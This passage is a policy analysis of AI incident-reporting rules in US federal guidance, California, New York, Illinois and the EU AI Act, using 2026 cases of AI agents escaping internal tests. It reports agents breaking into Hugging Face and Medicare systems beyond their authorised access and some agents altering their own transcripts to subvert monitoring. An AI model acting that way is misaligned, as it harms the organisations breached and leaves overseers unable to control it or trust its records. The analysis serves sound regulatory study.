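The agencies tell companies to score the severity of incidents but list "Incident Severity Scores" as an area for future work. They also write that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity. Until a common scale exists, each company decides how serious its own incident was, and that decision may affect how much of the guidance it follows.

Companies could plausibly score the 20 visa applications very differently. One might rate them as minor because the State Department processed none of them. Another might rate them higher because a model repeatedly submitted forms to a live government system over several months and nobody stopped it. OpenAI already made this kind of judgement when it decided that its agent's attempts to get data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare fell below its threshold for disclosure.

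It is reasonable for the agencies to wait before setting a scale, but they could publish a provisional minimum much sooner. Developers had disclosed only a few dozen cases by October, most of them with little harm, and a scale based on those might fit the next hundred badly. Companies and insurers would also struggle to abandon a poor scale once they had built it into their procedures. For the provisional minimum, the agencies might decide, for example, that any unauthorised entry into another organisation's system is serious enough for the company to notify that organisation and the government, whatever the agent did there. This rule would have covered the Medicare breach without anyone having to estimate the harm.

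### The organisations on the receiving end

Another criticism is that the guidance does too little for organisations that somebody else's agent breaks into. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) contends that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Ariel Parnes co-founded Mitiga, an incident response company that works for hacked organisations, so he has a commercial interest in the question, but the cases of 2026 give his argument some support. Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents it was dealing with, and Services Australia got its warning through an inbox for tips.

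The agencies do not appear to have replied to Parnes directly. The best defence of their approach is that they wrote for the organisations that run the agents, which can do most to prevent an incident and hold most of the evidence afterwards. If developers followed the advice on inbound channels and coordinating with affected parties, victims would get earlier warnings and know where to call. That defence depends on developers choosing to follow voluntary advice and noticing the incident.

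In *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December that CISA had since issued separate guidance for government agencies and critical infrastructure companies facing more AI-driven attacks. The advice partly answers the criticism, because containing an intrusion quickly helps whether a criminal or a faulty test caused it. The victim would still have to find out who was responsible, what the agent had been trying to do and whether it had left files elsewhere.

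CISA is well placed to help with those questions because it can receive reports from both victims and developers. A victim could send the technical traces of an unexplained intrusion, and a developer could send the addresses and accounts that an escaped agent had used. Mascellino reports that in November CISA added detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, to its incident reporting form. This detail describes what an intruder did but does not establish whether anyone instructed the intruder to do it. If CISA also asked developers for the names of the servers their agents had used, it could compare them with victims' reports and put the developer and victim in touch.

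## California, New York and Illinois: the state reporting laws

The federal guidance is voluntary, but three states have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful models to report incidents. California's law has applied since January 2026. New York and Illinois will follow in 2027 with almost the same definition of what developers must report. California officials decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell outside that definition, and Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no AI breakout had yet clearly met it.

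### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including those used for later fine-tuning. Companies that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year are large frontier developers and have further duties. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* listed five companies above both thresholds at the time: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

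Frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" involving their frontier models. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk

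A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

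The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), which coordinates California's response to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 24-hour duty applies only to critical safety incidents, and a loss of control does not become one until somebody has been hurt. Read literally, SB 53 would not require a developer to warn anyone that its agent had taken over a hospital's systems but had not yet injured a patient, unless the case also qualified as deception.

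The report gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OES must review every report from a developer and may review reports from the public. OES or the attorney general may pass developers' reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 gives OES no power to inspect a developer's records or order it to stop a model.

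Large developers must also send OES confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries could alert the state to dangerous behaviour that caused no injury, but only if the developer had assessed it as a catastrophic risk.

The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, OES must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary that anonymises and combines the incidents. Since few companies are covered and few events qualify, the first summaries may contain very little. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty clause does not apply to them.

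### The Hugging Face break-in under the four definitions

At an Assembly committee hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported his testimony in September but not which conditions he thought the break-in failed to meet. The text of the law makes the unmet conditions fairly clear for three of the four kinds of incident.

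The break-in could not qualify as a weights incident because nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. No report would have been due even if the agents had copied a frontier model's weights from Hugging Face or OpenAI.

The incident came closer to the definition of a catastrophic risk because the agents carried out a cyberattack with little human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. Either kind of conduct could satisfy part of the definition, but the agents would also have had to cause far more harm. Property includes intangible property, so lost data could count towards the $1 billion, although a fall in the value of a company's shares could not. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face disclosed suggests losses near that figure.

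The incident is most naturally described as a loss of control, but it caused no injury, which this part of the law requires before an incident must be reported. Under that rule, an agent could break into any number of companies and read whatever it found there without triggering a report.

Deception is harder to rule out because it does not require anyone to be hurt. METR found that some agents had altered their own transcripts. OpenAI could respond that it saw no effect on the logs its monitors rely on. But SB 53 covers a model that uses deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls or monitoring, and that wording could plausibly include an unsuccessful attempt.

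The exception for evaluations probably would not have helped OpenAI. It covers only deception, and only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, so it is narrower than Mission Local's summary, which limits the reporting duty to incidents outside an evaluation. For example, a developer might give a model a chance to disable its monitor to see whether it would do so and then lie about it. In ExploitGym, OpenAI had asked the agents to hack, within limits, but had not set out to test whether they would falsify their records. The company might argue that a hacking test with safeguards switched off encourages every kind of deception, and SB 53 does not specify how closely the design of an evaluation must match the behaviour.

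The deception itself, not the attack as a whole, would also have to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that similar agents could do serious damage to a power company or a hospital, but the altered records METR found were small, obvious experiments. OES's conclusion is therefore defensible, though less certain here than for the other kinds of incident.

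Snow testified 16 days before METR published its finding about the altered transcripts, so he may not have known about them. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that in December the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, still considered it unclear whether companies had been required to report any of the year's incidents.

OpenAI could have broken SB 53 even if it had no duty to report. A large developer must follow its own published safety framework, which has to cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight during internal use. Failing to follow the framework carries the same maximum penalty as failing to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the hack.

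### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, in almost the same words. Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to The National Law Review's *Illinois raises the bar for frontier AI governance*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate passed it, also lists these four kinds.

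| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives normal reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
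| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| First annual summary | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms the deadlines and recipients in the enacted Illinois law. The penalties and summary date in the table come from the Senate's version, and the start date comes from Fischer and Presta. Some of the law's other requirements begin later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must publish safety frameworks from January 2028.

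The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois runs from when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, which leaves more room for delay because a company could claim that it had not discovered an incident until it finished investigating. If the Hugging Face break-in had qualified, and both periods had begun when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials on 20 July, OpenAI would have had to report by 23 July in New York and Illinois and by 4 August in California. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before either deadline, but the shorter one would make more difference to a company that preferred to wait.

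The offices that receive reports have different strengths. An emergency agency is used to urgent calls and can contact the police or a utility, while New York's Department of Financial Services has long supervised companies and already receives cyber incident reports from banks and insurers. Its new office, which Matias and Zhang call DIGIT, can charge large developers for its running costs, and each developer must give it the names of three contacts. The office can also make rules requiring further information after a critical safety incident, and could use them to ask for the evidence that California's short form leaves out. It probably cannot expand the list of reportable incidents, because the legislature wrote that definition into the law.

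Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. The auditors will check whether each company follows its safety framework, including its procedures for identifying critical safety incidents. They could therefore find incidents that a company missed or failed to report.

### Whether federal action could displace the state laws

President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act, as The National Law Review notes. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. According to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*, the order did not itself override any state law, and a challenge would need further action by an agency or a court. Fischer and Presta's account of 30 November still describes American reporting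 requirements as resting largely on state rules, so the order had not displaced those rules by then.

Congress could override the state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract forbade a company from disclosing an incident, for example, OES might never receive a report.

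All three states also let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with incident reporting standards at least substantially equivalent to their own, and developers can then choose to comply with that instead. A developer that chooses the federal standard but fails to meet it violates state law, so a voluntary federal document could become binding on that developer. New York would still receive a copy of each report when the developer sent it to the federal government, but California's law doesn't require this. In the Senate's version of the Illinois law, the federal standard must also require independent audits.

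The October guidance on control incidents would probably not qualify as a substitute for state reporting, because it apparently sets no deadline for telling the government, though it covers more kinds of behaviour than the state laws. The reporting process that Emil Michael is designing for the White House would be a better candidate if it included a deadline. California officials should be wary of designating that process without arranging to receive copies of the reports, because they could stop learning about incidents at companies based in their state.

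### The argument over the threshold

According to San Francisco Public Press, the July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 required developers to report thefts of model weights, or unauthorised changes to them, that could lead to safety risks. An amendment of 5 September limited this to cases of death or injury. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, attributed the late changes to discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but could not explain individual edits. The bill's separate chapter on whistleblowers still covers weights incidents that cause property damage.

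New York also started with a broader definition. Its earlier bill covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, a model's escape and the loss of human control, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Sidhu and colleagues explain that critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore have had to report an event that hurt nobody, and the Hugging Face break-in might well have qualified. New York later replaced this definition with California's.

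Supporters of the narrow threshold can point out that Newsom vetoed Wiener's earlier, stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after heavy opposition from the industry. A law limited to catastrophic risk could pass, and other states could copy it. Companies also find it easier to establish within 15 days whether anyone was injured than whether odd behaviour might have led to something worse. An OES spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had never meant SB 53 to cover all cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Other laws already cover many of those incidents, and a narrow duty keeps the number of reports manageable.

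*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the best general defence of California's cautious approach. Lawmakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to reduce both risks by generating evidence for later laws. It lets companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices, and gives the government ways to verify their claims. Yet the report, whose contributors include people who have since joined OES, OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

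That conclusion supports the critics, because a law intended to produce evidence did not require a report on one of the year's most informative failures. In SB 53 the legislature declared that reporting should keep public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks". Requiring an injury defeats much of that purpose, since authorities learn of the danger only after someone has been hurt. The problem is especially serious for stolen weights. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, told San Francisco Public Press that a thief with full control of a model could train away its safeguards. The authorities would want to know about the theft before anyone used the model to build a weapon.

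A threshold that companies almost never reach also makes the law hard to test. Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If OES receives no reports, it cannot easily tell whether companies have had no qualifying incidents, failed to notice them or chosen not to report them. Its staff also get no practice in handling reports.

The critics have the stronger case. Too many reports would be a problem, but California could guard against that by requiring reports only of significant incidents, whether or not anyone was injured.

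OpenAI asked for a broader law on 21 August, a month after it announced its part in the break-in. It had once opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The definition might cover some near misses because it includes the word "could", but it would exclude an agent's takeover of its own developer's systems, such as the one that preceded the Hugging Face attack.

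GovAI also recommends that reporting rules cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 does not exclude unreleased models, and its report form includes a question about internal use, so stating explicitly that these incidents count would mainly remove doubt. The Hugging Face break-in still would not have been reportable unless lawmakers also changed the injury requirement.

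SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 2027 and every year afterwards, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The required review does not include the definition of a critical safety incident, although Newsom's spokesperson defended the law as "designed to be updated".

Bauer-Kahan proposed changing the law more directly in December 2026. Her Assembly Bill 1 would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to disclose loss-of-control incidents, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. Wiener supports amending SB 53 and wants it to cover more companies. The legislature can begin advancing Assembly Bill 1 in January.

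The lower casualty figure alone would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was hurt. The requirement to disclose loss of control probably would have, but SB 53 does not define that term, so a company could argue that an agent it eventually stopped was never out of control. Lawmakers could prevent that argument by adopting the federal definition of a control incident, which depends on what the agent did without instruction and which limits it broke.

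## The European Union's serious incident rules

California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act, like California's law, defines a reportable incident mainly by the harm it has caused, so lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and demanded more. By 6 December 2026 it had not opened formal proceedings against either company.

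### Two separate duties

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. These authorities are the national bodies that enforce product rules. A "provider" is roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market. High-risk systems include those used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or assessing borrowers, and safety components of regulated products, such as lifts.

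Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

One event could trigger both duties. Suppose a software company built a recruitment tool on an OpenAI model, and a fault in the model made the tool reject every applicant over 50. Once the high-risk rules apply, the software company would have to report the incident to its national authority, and OpenAI might also have to report it to the AI Office.

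An employer or hospital that notices a serious incident in a high-risk system it uses must tell the provider first and then the national authority. The authority must immediately notify the Commission, and it also informs the bodies that protect fundamental rights if the incident concerns those rights.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a July 2026 law that amends the Act, shortens this route for some companies. According to the law firm Abreu Advogados, providers of high-risk systems under the AI Office's exclusive supervision report directly to the Office. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. National authorities can ask the Office to act on such a system, but the Office has up to four months to tell them whether it will. Four months may be acceptable in a dispute over product rules, but a government would need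 an answer the same day if someone else's AI agent were in its network.

### When each duty applies

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Tech Policy Press noted. Providers of models already on the market when the duty began generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The GPT and Claude models that developers named in the 2026 incidents were released after the duty began.

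Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it probably has nothing to apply to until 2 December 2027. Its duty covers only high-risk systems, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The Omnibus, which came into force six days before Article 73 according to Cooley, moved those rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive purposes and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

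Even after those dates, the reporting duty will not apply to every high-risk system. The Act exempts systems that were already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If a company sold even one unit of a model beforehand, later units of that model are exempt too. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A recruitment tool that went on sale to private employers in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for as long as its maker did not significantly change the design.

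The European Parliament and the Council of the EU justified the delay by noting that technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities. Late standards are a good reason to postpone detailed design requirements but a weaker reason to postpone incident reporting, because a company doesn't need a standard to report that its software injured somebody. Missing authorities are a more serious problem, but the Commission could have received the reports in the meantime.

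### What counts as a serious incident

Both duties use the same definition. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
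- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" widens the definition. If software misread a scan and a doctor who relied on it gave the wrong treatment, the software would have led indirectly to the harm. The EU also includes discrimination and other violations of rights, which the American state laws leave out, and it does not require dozens of casualties or a billion dollars of damage. But some harm must have happened, so a near miss does not qualify.

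The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that industry has broadly criticized the Act for leaving many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission tried to clarify them in September 2025 with draft guidance on Article 73. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that the draft would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant, large-scale interference. Taylor Wessing (2025) adds that for property damage, the importance of the property and the permanence of the damage would both matter. These limits would spare authorities a report every time an AI system treated one person unfairly, but authorities could also miss a fault that affects many people slightly.

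### Deadlines and the contents of a report

Article 73 sets deadlines in days, while Article 55 requires a report only "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice specifies deadlines for Article 55 reports. The Code is voluntary, and developers can sign and follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

| Kind of incident | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models |
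|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | Not a separate category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a violation of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

The deadlines in Article 73 are maximums. Taylor Wessing explains that a provider must report once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and may send an incomplete report first. The Code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials on 20 July, so a five-day deadline would have expired around 25 July. California's deadline would have expired ten days later if its law had applied.

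The Code also lists what the first report should contain: the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, and the evidence that it was involved. The developer should describe what it has done in response and recommend what the authorities should do. The recommendations could be the most useful item in an emergency, because an official who has never dealt with an escaped agent may not know which accounts to block.

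A developer can submit its root cause analysis later, along with any pattern of related near misses. It therefore reports near misses only as background to an incident that qualified. It should send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The Commission has published a template for these reports. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make companies a little less reluctant to report, but the Office can still ask about whatever the report reveals. The Commission also drafted a separate template for high-risk systems alongside its guidance on Article 73, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025).

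Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. Article 55 has no such rule, although investigators of an escaped agent need one at least as much. For example, Article 55 did not require OpenAI to copy the agents' messages before it rebuilt its package store.

### The AI Office's first test

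On 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, Commission officials said they were in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. In October, Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the EU was investigating them. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent requests for information.

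A request for information is the mildest of the Office's powers, but companies must answer it in full. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that developers can be fined for failing to respond or for giving incomplete or misleading answers. METR could not compel answers when it investigated the break-in, so it had to rely on what OpenAI chose to release.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the requests in two October speeches without naming the companies. The requests cover security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to Constantin. The Office also wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to *EU 'currently assessing'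 OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The timing of the requests is less clear. Stanciuc dates them to October, but Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described a first set in early September, when the Commission would not identify the recipients. On 9 October the Commission convened its Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, for a special meeting on models escaping control. The panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which gives the Office a source of warnings other than the developers.

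A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so Fischer and Presta's statement at the end of November that the Office had "opened an investigation" is only loosely true. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the rules for such proceedings, which took effect on 10 August. They give a company the right to see the Commission's file and respond in writing to its preliminary findings. The proceedings can end in a fine of up to 3% of the company's yearly sales.

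A case against OpenAI could be about risk assessment instead of late or inadequate reporting. Article 55 also requires developers to assess and reduce the risks their models pose, and Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This would be a more important charge, because better reporting would not have kept the agents out of Hugging Face. But the break-in happened about three weeks before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI would probably argue that the Commission cannot punish it for conduct in July, so the Commission would have a stronger case if the failure continued after 2 August.

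### Whether OpenAI had to report

None of the four harms in the definition clearly fits the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody died, Hugging Face is not a power grid or a hospital, and it had locked the agents out by 13 July. The break-in did some damage to its property, but the company repaired its systems, and "serious harm" suggests something worse.

The agents may have interfered with fundamental rights if they read people's personal data, because the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains that unauthorised access to personal data is a reportable breach under data protection law even without a human attacker. That separate reporting duty falls mainly on the organisation responsible for the data, which would have been Hugging Face rather than OpenAI. A security breach does not prove that anybody broke data protection law. Under the draft guidance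 for high-risk systems, interference with fundamental rights would count as a serious incident only if it was large-scale.

The Commission has avoided these difficulties by treating serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents in its guidelines for general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The legislature listed four harms, and the Commission cannot add a fifth through guidance. A court might still accept the Commission's interpretation. Article 55 requires developers to protect their models against theft, and the AI Office could hardly supervise that protection if it heard about a stolen model only after somebody had used it to do harm. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question, and it has not yet had a case.

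Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the break-in was reportable but future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to this article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack, but it supports their claim less than the link implies.

The best argument that OpenAI owed no report rests on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, not on the amount of harm. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and they escaped during an internal test. Küsters therefore concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules.

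The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it is unclear how that limit applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026). The wording favours OpenAI, because the Act describes real-world testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and OpenAI did not intend to do this at Hugging Face. The exemption's purpose supports the opposite reading, since lawmakers could safely exempt laboratory research only if its effects were contained.

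OpenAI's position is also weak because the exemption for unreleased models would not obviously cover the other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, also treat everything a developer makes from one large initial training run as the same model, before and after release. If the research model came from the same run as a product on the European market, the Commission could argue that Article 55 applied to the research model too.

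OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report under the wording of the Act alone. But it had signed the Code of Practice in full, which committed it to reporting serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. A signatory that ignored this commitment could expect the AI Office to examine the rest of its compliance more closely. Companies that haven't signed the Code, such as Meta, which declined to in 2025, have only the Act's disputed definition of a serious incident and its requirement to report "without undue delay" to guide them.

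OpenAI has since filed another report with the EU, about a German wiki that AI agents had hijacked. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that nobody has explained which obligation the company was meeting. The agents stole nothing and did no measurable harm, so none of the Code's deadlines obviously applied. The two reports suggest that OpenAI would rather report a doubtful case than argue about the definition while the Office is assessing its conduct, though a company under less scrutiny might choose differently.

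If Küsters is right, the reporting rules do not cover the models that most need them, including the internal models involved in the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers reach in such cases, although the EU maintains that its existing rules are adequate.

The EU could remove most of the doubt by adding serious cybersecurity breaches to the definition and stating that the research exemption ends when a model affects outside systems. The first change would turn the Commission's guidelines into law. The second would not affect ordinary research, because tests that stayed contained would remain exempt from reporting. Neither change would cover an agent that took over only its own developer's systems. Amending the Act need not take years, since the Omnibus went from proposal to law in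 about eight months.

### Investigation and lessons after a report

Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system, assesses the risk and corrects the fault, while the national authority has seven days to take any measures of its own. Under the Code, the developer of a general-purpose model also analyses the cause itself. GovAI criticises the EU rules because a report does not automatically lead to an independent investigation, and because the rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

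The AI Office can go further by evaluating a general-purpose model, appointing independent experts to help, and requiring the developer to give them technical access. Unlike METR, these experts would not need the company's invitation or have to let it edit their report. But the Office may decide not to use these powers, and using them might take months. An evaluation also focuses on the model. To find out why OpenAI's staff let the test continue on 27 June, the Office would have to ask in a request for information and judge whether the answer was complete.

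National authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents, but the Commission has no duty to warn other developers, so lessons the Office learns may not reach them. Suppose a European company had hired Irregular, the contractor whose faulty test environment let Anthropic's models reach the internet. Reports from Irregular's American clients might have shown the Office what their cases had in common, yet the European company could have kept using the same environment. The Office could send developers a short technical warning without naming anyone or revealing trade secrets, and it probably needs no new law to do so.

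## Reporting systems in aviation, medicine and cybersecurity

Aviation, medicine and cybersecurity have decades of experience with the choices about incident reporting that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union are now making for AI. Some of their reporting systems work much better than others. American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially since the 1970s. Hospitals collect error reports from their staff, and companies report hacks to dozens of federal offices.

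### Nine industries compared

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries chosen for their well-established incident reporting: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They reviewed the literature on these industries and on AI governance, identified seven choices involved in designing a reporting system, and then classified selected systems from each industry by these choices.

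The table applies the seven choices to two American systems. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes confidential reports from people who work in aviation. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require reports of hacking once its detailed rules are final.

| Choice | Options | ASRS | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning, or accountability for harm | Learning | Mainly learning and warning others |
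| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, employees, companies, governments and others | Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and others, to NASA | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Safety | Security |
| How far the risk has developed | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Mostly hazards and near misses | Substantial incidents and ransom payments |
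| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential, then deleted | Known to CISA, with limits on disclosure |
| What follows a report | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Alerts and a public database | Analysis and anonymised warnings |

A mistake by Irregular illustrates the fourth choice. The internet connection it left open in its test environment was a hazard, which became a situation once a model was running there. If the model had reached a real company's website and stopped, that would have been a near miss. Instead, the model broke in, which caused harm.

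Wei and Heim found that systems meant for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals usually require opposite designs. People describe their mistakes most candidly to someone who cannot punish them, but a regulator that wants to punish companies needs to know their names and needs a law that requires them to report. A government that wants both learning and accountability may therefore need two systems. The EU's rules for general-purpose models test whether one system can do both, because the AI Office asks developers for a frank analysis of what went wrong and can also fine them.

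In most of the nine industries, regulators run the mandatory systems, which generally cover only severe harm. Agencies without regulatory powers tend to run voluntary systems for learning from incidents. Wei and Heim also found that vague definitions help companies avoid reporting. When the US road safety regulator did not make clear which documents on defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the defects existed or that they affected safety. One carmaker later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified.

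The study is a limited guide to AI. Wei and Heim did not weigh the costs of reporting against its benefits, and they chose industries with robust systems, which left out any where reporting was tried and abandoned. Their framework is useful for identifying which designs fit together, but it can't establish how many accidents a given design would prevent.

### How a confidential report travels through NASA

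On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for sharing the warning with other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had good reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which does aeronautical research but does not regulate airlines, to receive and analyse the reports. Wei and Heim attribute much of the trust in ASRS to this arrangement.

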